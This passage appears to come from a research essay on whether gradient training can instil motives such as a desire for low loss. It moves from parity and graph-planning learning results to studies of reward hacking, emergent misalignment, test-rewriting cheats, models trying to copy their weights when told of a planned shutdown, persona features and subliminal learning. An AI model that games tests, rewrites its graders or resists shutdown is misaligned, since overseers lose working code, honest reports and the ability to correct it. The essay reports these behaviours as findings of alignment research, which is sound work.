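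*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data that change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set the relative strength of the two. Web text is probably now like this, since language models write some of it and developers train later models on it. Each pretraining step still treats the text as fixed. Training would favor models that make text easier to predict only if developers added an outer loop, for instance by repeatedly keeping the models that best predict text those models have influenced.

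## How far can a step-by-step gradient reach?

Christiano asked anyone who expects gradient descent to miss an improvement to explain what would stop it. Gradient descent can miss some computations because unfinished versions of them do not lower the loss, so the gradient does not point toward the finished version. The clearest cases are artificial problems for which researchers know which computation would work, know that the network could perform it, and supply the correct answer to every example.

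### A problem without partial credit

A parity function takes a string of bits and returns whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Suppose the strings have four bits and the chosen positions are the first, third and fourth. The string 1011 has three ones in those positions, so its answer is "odd", while 1101 has two, so its answer is "even". The learner sees strings with their answers and has to work out which positions were chosen.

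| Positions the network counts | Correct answers on the 16 strings |
|---|---|
| First | 8 |
| First and third | 8 |
| First, third and fourth | 16 |
| All four | 8 |

In a parity task, finding only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found two of the three does no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time.

With four bits there are only 16 possible sets of positions, so a learner could try them all. With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient gives almost no help in choosing among them. Their theorem takes a network with fixed weights and compares the exact gradients, averaged over all possible strings, that it would receive for each of the 2^n possible targets on n bits:

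average squared distance of a gradient from the mean gradient ≤ G² / 2^n

G² bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, and it does not depend on the target. For 30 bits, the typical distance is at most G/32,768, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever positions are right. The theorem applies to every architecture and covers both squared error and binary cross-entropy.

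For squared error, the reason takes only a few lines. Write the answers as 1 and −1. The gradient for a weight w is the average over all strings of

(network's output − correct answer) × s

where s is the rate at which w changes the output on that string. Only the average of (correct answer × s) depends on the target. Different parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, so s cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. If we square this average for each target and add up the squares over all 2^n targets, the total is just the average of s². The typical target's share is that amount divided by 2^n.

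Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on parity problems with bit strings of different lengths. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing, although they were large enough to compute any parity.

Forty random 30-bit strings with their answers almost always contain enough information to determine the positions, and a computer can find those positions by solving linear equations. The averaging in the gradient loses this information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn parities in a reasonable time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are carefully designed, which doesn't require knowing the target. So the obstacle applies to ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights, which are also the ones that matter for language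 models.

Parity rules out the strongest version of the view that supervised training can teach a model something it has not already done. The training data give the right answer every time, the gradient is exact, and some setting of the weights would bring the loss to zero, yet training does not find it. The two-weight network failed because it started at zero, where it had no gradient. Here the network starts with random weights and has a nonzero gradient, but that gradient carries almost no information about the target.

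### Functions with a staircase

A small change to the problem makes it easy. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared a single product of ten bits with a sum that builds up to the same product:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

A five-layer network trained on strings of 30 bits learned the sum almost perfectly, but an identical network trained on the product alone made no progress. Tracking the terms separately showed that the first network learned them in order of complexity, starting with x₁ and eventually reaching the ten-bit product that the second network could not learn.

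A four-bit version shows where the partial credit comes from. The table gives the lowest mean squared error that a network can reach with the products it has built so far:

| Products built so far | Target: sum of four terms | Target: x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| x₁ | 3 | 1 |
| x₁, x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, each product lowers the error as soon as the network learns it, and the next product needs only one more bit. Learning the first three products does not lower the error when the target is the single product.

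Most functions lie somewhere between these extremes. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty with a number they call the leap. To find it, arrange the terms in the best possible order and count how many new bits each term adds to those already used. The largest of these counts is the leap. The four-term sum has a leap of 1 and the four-bit product a leap of 4. For strings of d bits, they conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as

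d^(leap − 1)

or as d when the leap is 1. For 100 bits, and ignoring constants, this is about 100 steps for the sum and a million for the product. One intermediate term can make a great difference. A product of six bits takes about 10 billion steps by this formula, but adding the product of the first three to the target cuts that to about 10,000. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks on bell-curve inputs, with some technical changes to SGD. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), had shown that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if its leap is 1, and that nearly all such functions qualify.

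The computational reading depends on the phrase "nearly present", which these results make measurable. A computation is nearly present if the network needs only one new ingredient before the loss falls. Training time rises rapidly with the number of ingredients the network must acquire together, so large leaps are possible but slow. Progress towards them can also be hard to see. In one of Abbe and colleagues' runs, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of bits.

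### The missing first step

Teacher forcing supplies every intermediate token in a language model's training sequences, but this doesn't always give the model a series of steps it can learn one at a time. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports a case in which teacher forcing removes such a series.

Their task is to find a route through a graph, a set of numbered points with connections between them. Several paths of the same length lead out from a central point. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the route from the centre to the goal. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because only one connection leads into each point after the centre.

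Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs with the full correct route for each. They then tested them on new graphs of the same shape with different numbering. The pretrained model GPT-2 large chose the right path about as often as random guessing would:

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Route written backwards | Route hidden from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
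| 2 paths of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The lengths include the centre. A small transformer and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, also did no better than guessing after ordinary training.

The cause is a shortcut created by teacher forcing. When the model predicts the third point on the route, it has already been given the second, and only one connection leads onward from there. The model can find that connection and copy the point at its other end without considering the goal. To check this, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained models a randomly chosen first step. On every type of graph except the one with 20 paths, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, even when it led away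 from the goal.

Once the shortcut predicts the later points with near certainty, their gradients shrink to almost nothing, and only the first step still has a substantial loss. That step requires tracing the whole path back from the goal. If the network had ten candidate operations for each of four stages, only one of the 10,000 combinations would find the right first step, so the learner again faces a problem similar to parity. When the researchers trained GPT-2 large on the first step alone, it again did no better than guessing. The shortcut therefore does harm by removing the gradients that could have led to the solution.

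Both successful changes in the table restore those signals. Writing the route backwards turns every prediction into a simple lookup. In the last column, the researchers replaced the route in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict all the points from the graph alone. On graphs with five paths, it learned the points nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre, finding a step-by-step order by itself. This method was much less reliable than reversing the route. It failed on the longest paths and on the graph with 20 paths, and among the models trained from scratch it worked only for the small transformer on the simplest graph. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that transformers also solve the task when they learn to predict several tokens at once. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching,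 and Supervision Adulteration*, traces the failure to excess supervision, which the shortcut absorbs.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how far training can get without shorter paths to learn from first. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each model on paths of a single length and gave it only the correct first step. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to trace paths with three points beyond the centre but not four. This fits the earlier failures, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest paths had four such points. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five and failed completely at six.

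Models that had learned from five-point paths could also solve paths of up to eight points, but models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing. The networks could therefore perform the computation, and doing so would have lowered their loss, but the gradient did not lead them to it. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved twenty-point paths after only 20 updates.

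Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that it is unclear how often this happens with ordinary text. Text calls for many short plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that language models often already represent a particular noun when they choose between "a" and "an", but planning one word ahead is only a small leap.

### Reinforcement from rare successes

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model graphs with ten paths of ten points and rewarded it only for a fully correct route. The model could write out its reasoning, but it never found a correct route, so it received no useful updates. Three methods meant to give finer feedback or encourage more varied answers also failed.

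The model did learn the hard graphs when the researchers mixed in an equal number of graphs with five paths of five points each. Some easier graphs did not help. With only two paths to choose from, the model learned to explore two and then answer, and with paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. An easier task helps only if it trains part of what the harder task needs. A mixture of all the graph types also worked, so the researchers did not have to pick the right type. Web text is a similar mixture, which may be one reason pretraining builds so many abilities that nobody planned a curriculum for.

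Reinforcement learning can also succeed after next-token prediction seems to have stalled. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to give the parity of a 50-bit string. In 25% of the training examples, the running parity after each bit was shown before the answer, and the other 75% gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the models were still right only about half the time when they always chose the most probable token. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and accuracy quickly rose to 100%.

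This looks as if reinforcement found a computation that exact gradients had missed, but prediction had already learned it. When the researchers sampled from a model instead of taking the most probable token, it wrote a long answer about 25% of the time, and those answers were right. The short answers were guesses. Overall accuracy was therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

Choosing the most probable token hid the long answers. Every long answer starts with the first bit, and half of the short ones happen to start with the same token. If a share p of the examples are long, then after that token the model continues with probability

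p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This exceeds one half only if p is above one third. When p is 0.25, it is 0.4, so stopping is the most probable choice, and the model gives the first bit as its answer.

Reinforcement raises the share of long answers because they succeed twice as often as short ones. In the simplest method Tsilivis and colleagues tested, the model trains only on its own correct answers, which doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. After one round, the share rises from 25% to 40%, which passes the threshold. Even if only 1% of answers were long at first, six rounds would be enough. They proved this for a simplified model, provided the worked examples are not exponentially rare.

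The same pattern appeared in models learning to multiply. When worked examples made up 25% of the training data, accuracy on five-digit numbers was close to zero after prediction alone and rose rapidly under reinforcement. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked examples, the models never learned the long method from prediction, so reinforcement had nothing to amplify. The behavioural reading therefore describes the reinforcement stage well. The new computation came from the supervised stage, where some examples broke the problem into steps, each with its own target.

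*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) builds such steps without written intermediate answers. It trains a model on the parity of the first few bits, feeds the resulting internal state back in as an extra input, and then adds another bit to the problem. In each phase, the model only has to combine one new bit with a result it already has.

### Whether a desire for low loss has intermediate steps

These experiments weaken both sides of the dispute between Christiano and Turner. Training may not find a computation that would lower the loss, even with a perfect target for every example. We also can't infer much from a computation's absence at the start, because a series of steps that each lower the loss can take training far from its starting weights. To predict whether a motive will develop, we would need to know whether its parts improve predictions one at a time.

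A gradient could plausibly build the early parts of a desire for accurate prediction step by step. The network needs some estimate of how predictable the next token is anyway, and planning how to use its own computation could build on that estimate. But caring about accuracy outside the text would not improve its predictions, so the gradient seems to stop short of the part that would worry safety researchers most.

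A desire for a low number in the loss register looks even harder to reach than parity. The network would need a representation of the register, a preference about the number in it, and a link from that preference to its predictions. Any one of these alone leaves the predictions unchanged. Even with all three in place, the desire would not bring the large benefit that a complete solution to parity does.

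This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has measured whether a desire for low loss has such intermediate steps. Parity problems use random bits and have a single solution, whereas text has many partial regularities and a pretrained network already has millions of features to combine. The leap is counted in bits, and there is no agreed unit for counting the parts of a motive. Researchers could test the idea directly by slightly strengthening a candidate feature in a trained network and checking whether the loss falls, but they would first have to find a feature that is part of such a desire.

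The parts could also develop because they are useful for something else. By training on the easier graphs, Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned a way of searching that it also needed for the harder ones. Similarly, a model that learns to predict characters who pursue goals may acquire many of the parts of a motive, even if that motive would not have lowered the loss by itself.

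## Can training text instill a motive the model never acted on?

Researchers have tested whether text can give a model a motive by training models on text written for that purpose and observing what they do. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a behaviour itself and training reinforces it. Other training data demonstrate the behaviour through examples that a person or another model wrote. The least direct data only describe it, stating that some AI system acts in a certain way or wants a certain thing. On the behavioural reading, training can strengthen only behaviour the model has sampled.

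### Documents that describe reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the task, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of documents in the style of pretraining text. One set described a fictional world where Claude, Anthropic's model, aims to maximise its reward above all else and hacks whenever it can. The other described one where Claude aims to do what users intend and never hacks. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, but neither contained an example of it.

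The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to hack. In one, the user wanted a positive review of a phone, and the model could hack by exaggerating its features or ignoring reported problems. The models reasoned on a scratchpad that they believed nobody would monitor, so the researchers could also count how often they reasoned about getting reward:

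| Model and measure | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku model, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku model, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two other models were partial exceptions. One did not hack more after the first set of documents, and the other, which often failed to stay on task, did not hack less after the second.

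Training on these documents directly raised the probability of sentences about Claude, not of dishonest phone reviews. The hacking increased because the network uses some of the same weights to predict text about Claude and to answer as an assistant. The behavioural reading cannot explain this. The motive was not completely new, since the Haiku model already reasoned about reward in one answer out of a thousand. But the model generated no answers while it trained on the documents, so training could not have reinforced those rare ones.

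The "never hacks" documents also made the XL model reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents in that set that presented following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. The model seems to have learned the aim of maximising reward from these documents, along with a harmless way to pursue it.

Most of the effect disappeared after realistic post-training. When the only further training was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set of documents. Realistic post-training reduced the rate to about zero, but small increases in subtler hacking remained. Supervised post-training removed more of the effect than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues think this is because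 supervised training uses answers from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model samples itself.

An effect can also disappear from a model's behaviour and still influence later training. In another experiment, the researchers took models that reasoned very little about reward after supervised training, and trained them with a grader that accepted hacks. All of them hacked more, but the models that had earlier been trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had supplied an idea that reinforcement could then strengthen, a route Turner allowed for in 2025.

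### Descriptions in pretraining from scratch

Hu and colleagues used between 92 and 150 million tokens on a single subject, all at the end of pretraining, so the effect might depend on this concentration. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) spread such documents through the whole run. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was extra documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems acted as their developers would want in one model's documents but not in the other's. For a third model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most text about AI.

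They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose that action. The researchers had written the extra documents to match some of these questions but not others.

| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
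| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions therefore affect a model's choices even when they make up a small part of pretraining. The documents about misaligned AI had a weak effect that did not extend to the unmatched questions, perhaps because ordinary web text already contained so many stories of dangerous AI that more of them added little. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model given the aligned documents still made misaligned choices only 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given the misaligned documents also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, although other schedules for adding such documents did produce a lasting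 increase.

### Biases left out of training

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that grade answers in reinforcement learning. According to the documents, these graders prefer, for example, recipes that contain chocolate and answers about sports that ask which teams the user likes. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases but held a few out. The model had read about the held-out biases but had never seen anyone exploit them, so if it exploited them anyway, it had probably learned something more general than a list of habits.

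Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. After training it on the documents, they sampled answers from the model itself. For most of these answers, they instructed it to maximise the reward model's score and started its reasoning with a statement of that goal. They then deleted the reasoning, so only the final answers entered the next stage of training. The model had therefore acted on the motive, but only when instructed to.

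They compared two ways of training on these answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. DPO made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers alone made it exploit the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after being trained on the documents.

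Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter was flawed and that some training answers probably passed up opportunities to exploit a held-out bias. Cross-entropy loss raises the probability of everything in the target answer, so it would also teach the model to pass up such opportunities. In a DPO pair, usually neither answer took the opportunity, so the model learned nothing about it from the comparison. If this explanation is right, the model learned to pass up these opportunities in supervised training because the gradient points so exactly at the target answer. That exactness is an advantage in building a general motive only if the examples are consistent with the motive.

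### Demonstrations of cheating and of insecure code

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on demonstrations alone. Its 1,073 short dialogues covered 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each dialogue, the user asked for something like an email and explained how they would grade it, such as by counting polite phrases. The assistant then wrote a poor answer that scored well. The researchers removed dialogues with harmful or dishonest content, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on the rest, and compared them with models trained on dialogues without reward hacking.

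The trained GPT-4.1 went well beyond the examples. It tried to hack a chess program in 94% of games, although the prompt did not suggest this. When it could choose a grader, it tended to choose one who was likely to overlook poor work, and when it could write its own reward function, it often wrote one that always gave the maximum. It sometimes said that AI systems should rule over humans, and sometimes tried to copy its own weights when it learned of a planned shutdown. The dialogues had demonstrated cheating, but had not demonstrated or described a wish to survive. Fine-tuning on the coding tasks alone did not produce this broader misalignment.

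Betley and colleagues (2025) had found an even wider gap between the training examples and the resulting behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found such misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

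The comparison conditions matter more than these rates. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the results: models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The code was nearly the same in the teaching version, so the difference seems to come from what the examples imply about whoever wrote the answers. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious, but writing the same code for a security course doesn't suggest malice. But when Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model on each of the insecure-code datasets, the teaching version produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the original version.

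The fine-tuning data in this experiment demonstrated one narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, without stating a motive for it. The model did not need to generate insecure code or hostile opinions itself before training changed its answers.

### Demonstrations followed by reinforcement

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how a few demonstrations affect later reinforcement learning. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the solution in a Python file. A second file tested the solution. A model could cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passed, or by changing the numbers or the target.

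The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, so about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or roughly 190, were cheats. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on this data, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still hardly ever cheated, but the same reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning, the rate stayed near zero throughout.

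Reinforcement can multiply even a very small share of cheats, because cheating passes the test more reliably than honest attempts do. The same thing happened with the long parity answers that Tsilivis and colleagues studied. In a separate experiment with three smaller models and 2,000 examples each, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made the cheating start earlier.

Llama 3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even after fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. Demonstrations may also influence which cheat a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test file, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement alone changed the problem instead. The two models also differ in size, which may explain part of this difference.

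The cheating also spread, in a different form, to another set of programming problems called HumanEval, where the models wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their code. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed those tests, the share that used this cheat rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit tests. They do not claim the models had a hidden aim, since a loophole and a reward are enough to explain the cheating.

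### Strengthening a character the model already knew

Training on text alone changed what models did, including in ways that no example had shown, so the behavioural reading fails for general tendencies as well as for single tokens. Defenders of the computational reading can accept this, because they hold that the models had already learned to represent cheats, villains and reward-obsessed machines in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only made an existing character more active.

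In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for such characters inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the insecure-code result and extended it to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and artificially strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of these features had the most control over misaligned answers.

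The strongest feature was one the researchers called the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests at that level.

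Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a malicious character, because doing so makes the bad advice more probable and lowers the loss. The character's features are active on the training examples, so the update strengthens their connections to the bad answers. The character comes with other behaviours, so the model starts recommending crimes as well. A hostile motive can thus lower the loss on insecure code, but nobody has found a similar benefit for a desire for low loss.

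Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for bad advice or insecure code, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so it could hardly have specified an entire malicious character. They infer that such a character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

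Nadaf tested the account by looking for the character before fine-tuning had taken place. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read identical answers under two prompts, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The difference in its internal activity gave a small set of directions that the model used to represent who was speaking. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing those directions from its activity:

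| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the speaker directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, speaker directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. The model had already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether the directions came from pretraining.

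There are other reasons for caution. Comparing features before and after fine-tuning can reveal only features that the autoencoder already contains, so the method would miss a motive that fine-tuning built from scratch. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learn to write insecure code before they become misaligned, and stopping early avoids the misalignment. The malicious character therefore can't be necessary for learning the task, though it may still reduce the remaining loss. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

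### Whose character it is

If a model has already learned about many villains, it is less obvious why training on text about them doesn't make it behave like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated this in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In one, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful advice made at most 35% misaligned. They searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination.

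They then fine-tuned models on these human-written pages. The models often became incoherent but not clearly misaligned. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random pages. So the villainous content mattered, but only when it appeared as an answer to a user. The phrasing of the model-written pairs may also have contributed, since models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

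Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. This would also help explain why descriptions worked for Hu and colleagues. Their documents were about Claude, so a model that identified as Claude, or at least as a similar assistant, would be more likely to apply them to its own answers. A web page about a fictional tyrant has no such connection to the assistant.

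The persona account supports the computational reading of fine-tuning, but it raises the question of how the model acquired its characters in pretraining. The model learned them by predicting text that people had written, without having to sample a villain's speech first. A motive can develop gradually this way, because recognising an insult, expecting a threat to follow it and keeping track of what the villain wants would each improve the predictions a little. So supervised training can build representations of motives that the model never acted on, provided that those motives help to predict someone in the text.

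### A motive or a role

A representation of a villain's aims is not yet an aim of the model's own. An actor who plays a poisoner knows what the poisoner wants and can improvise a new scene, but puts the bottle down when the play ends. The questions that Tice and colleagues used measure, in their own words, how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" persona will behave. Researchers can distinguish a role from a simple habit and from a motive by changing two things separately, the model's beliefs about how to achieve the supposed aim and the cue that calls up the character:

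| If the model has | A new belief about what achieves the aim | Removing the cue for the character |
|---|---|---|
| A simple habit | Leaves the behaviour unchanged | Leaves the behaviour unchanged |
| A role | Changes the behaviour | Stops the behaviour |
| A motive of its own | Changes the behaviour | Leaves the behaviour in place |

Real cases will be less clear, because a habit can also depend on a cue. But a test that changes only beliefs cannot distinguish a role from a motive, since a model that plays a reward-seeker well will also work out what a reward-seeker would do.

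Two groups have already run belief tests. Sheshadri and colleagues showed their Llama model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. They checked whether the model exploited the preference more when it was attributed to a reward model. The difference was small and uncertain. When they ran a version of the experiment with a Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training, which is some evidence that the model really aims to please reward models. Højmark and colleagues used their method, which trains opposite beliefs about the grader into a model, on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for a version trained to reward hack.

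Researchers have paid less attention to the cue that prompts the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, using either 3,000 demonstrations mixed with ordinary conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. Both methods worked. But the training data concerned a fictitious model called PRISM-4, and the researchers' prompts told the model that it was PRISM-4. If the model opposed AI regulation only under that name, it would be playing a role. Running the same tests under other names, and without any name, would show how far the behaviour depends on the name.

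The ease with which further training removes a behaviour is weaker evidence about whether the model acquired a motive. Wang and colleagues reduced the misaligned answers of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. This fits a model that had switched roles and could switch back, but a weak motive might disappear just as fast. Training text can also fail to change what later training teaches. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents set in a world where people had come to see reward hacking by AI as helpful for safety research. The model still became broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that training generalises better when the text both shows a behaviour and explains the value behind it.

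If every prompt cues a deployed assistant to play a role, that role may be as dangerous as a motive. The difference between a role and a motive matters more when the situation changes, because a model with a motive would keep pursuing it without those cues.

### What the text supplies and what the loss supplies

None of these studies shows ordinary pretraining producing a desire for low loss. Most began with a pretrained model and added text that researchers had chosen for its content. Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, but their questions covered topics such as deception, shutdown and power, not whether a model cared about its loss or the accuracy of its predictions.

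The experiments with described motives also suggest that the content of the text matters more here than the loss function. Hu and colleagues used the same loss for both sets of documents, but one set made the models hack more and the other usually made them hack less. By the same mechanism, a model that read millions of documents about language models craving low loss might start to act as if it craved low loss. Documents about models indifferent to their loss would teach the opposite, although training would minimise cross-entropy in both cases. To show that minimising the loss creates the desire, researchers would have to find the desire in a model whose training text never mentioned it.

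## Does the update follow the target text or the computation behind it?

In most experiments with described or demonstrated motives, a reader could have found the trait, or at least the bad behaviour that suggested it, in the training text. In some other experiments, a model picks up a preference from text that shows no sign of it. In others, researchers train on the same answers and change only the prompt. If the target tokens alone determined what a model learns, the preference should not transfer and changing the prompt should make no difference.

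### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the first effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

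The effect has been replicated in open models, though unevenly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) trained each student on 10,000 lists. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference. But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

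The exact tokens still matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing the data, destroys the signal. But the same tokens teach the preference mainly to students that started from the same weights as the teacher.

### Why the first step points towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights help. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d, a list with one entry per parameter. Let J be the table of rates at which each parameter affects each output on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have then changed by Jd. The student has not moved yet, so Jd is also its error. If the loss is half the squared error, the student's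 first step is

step = η Jᵀ(Jd)

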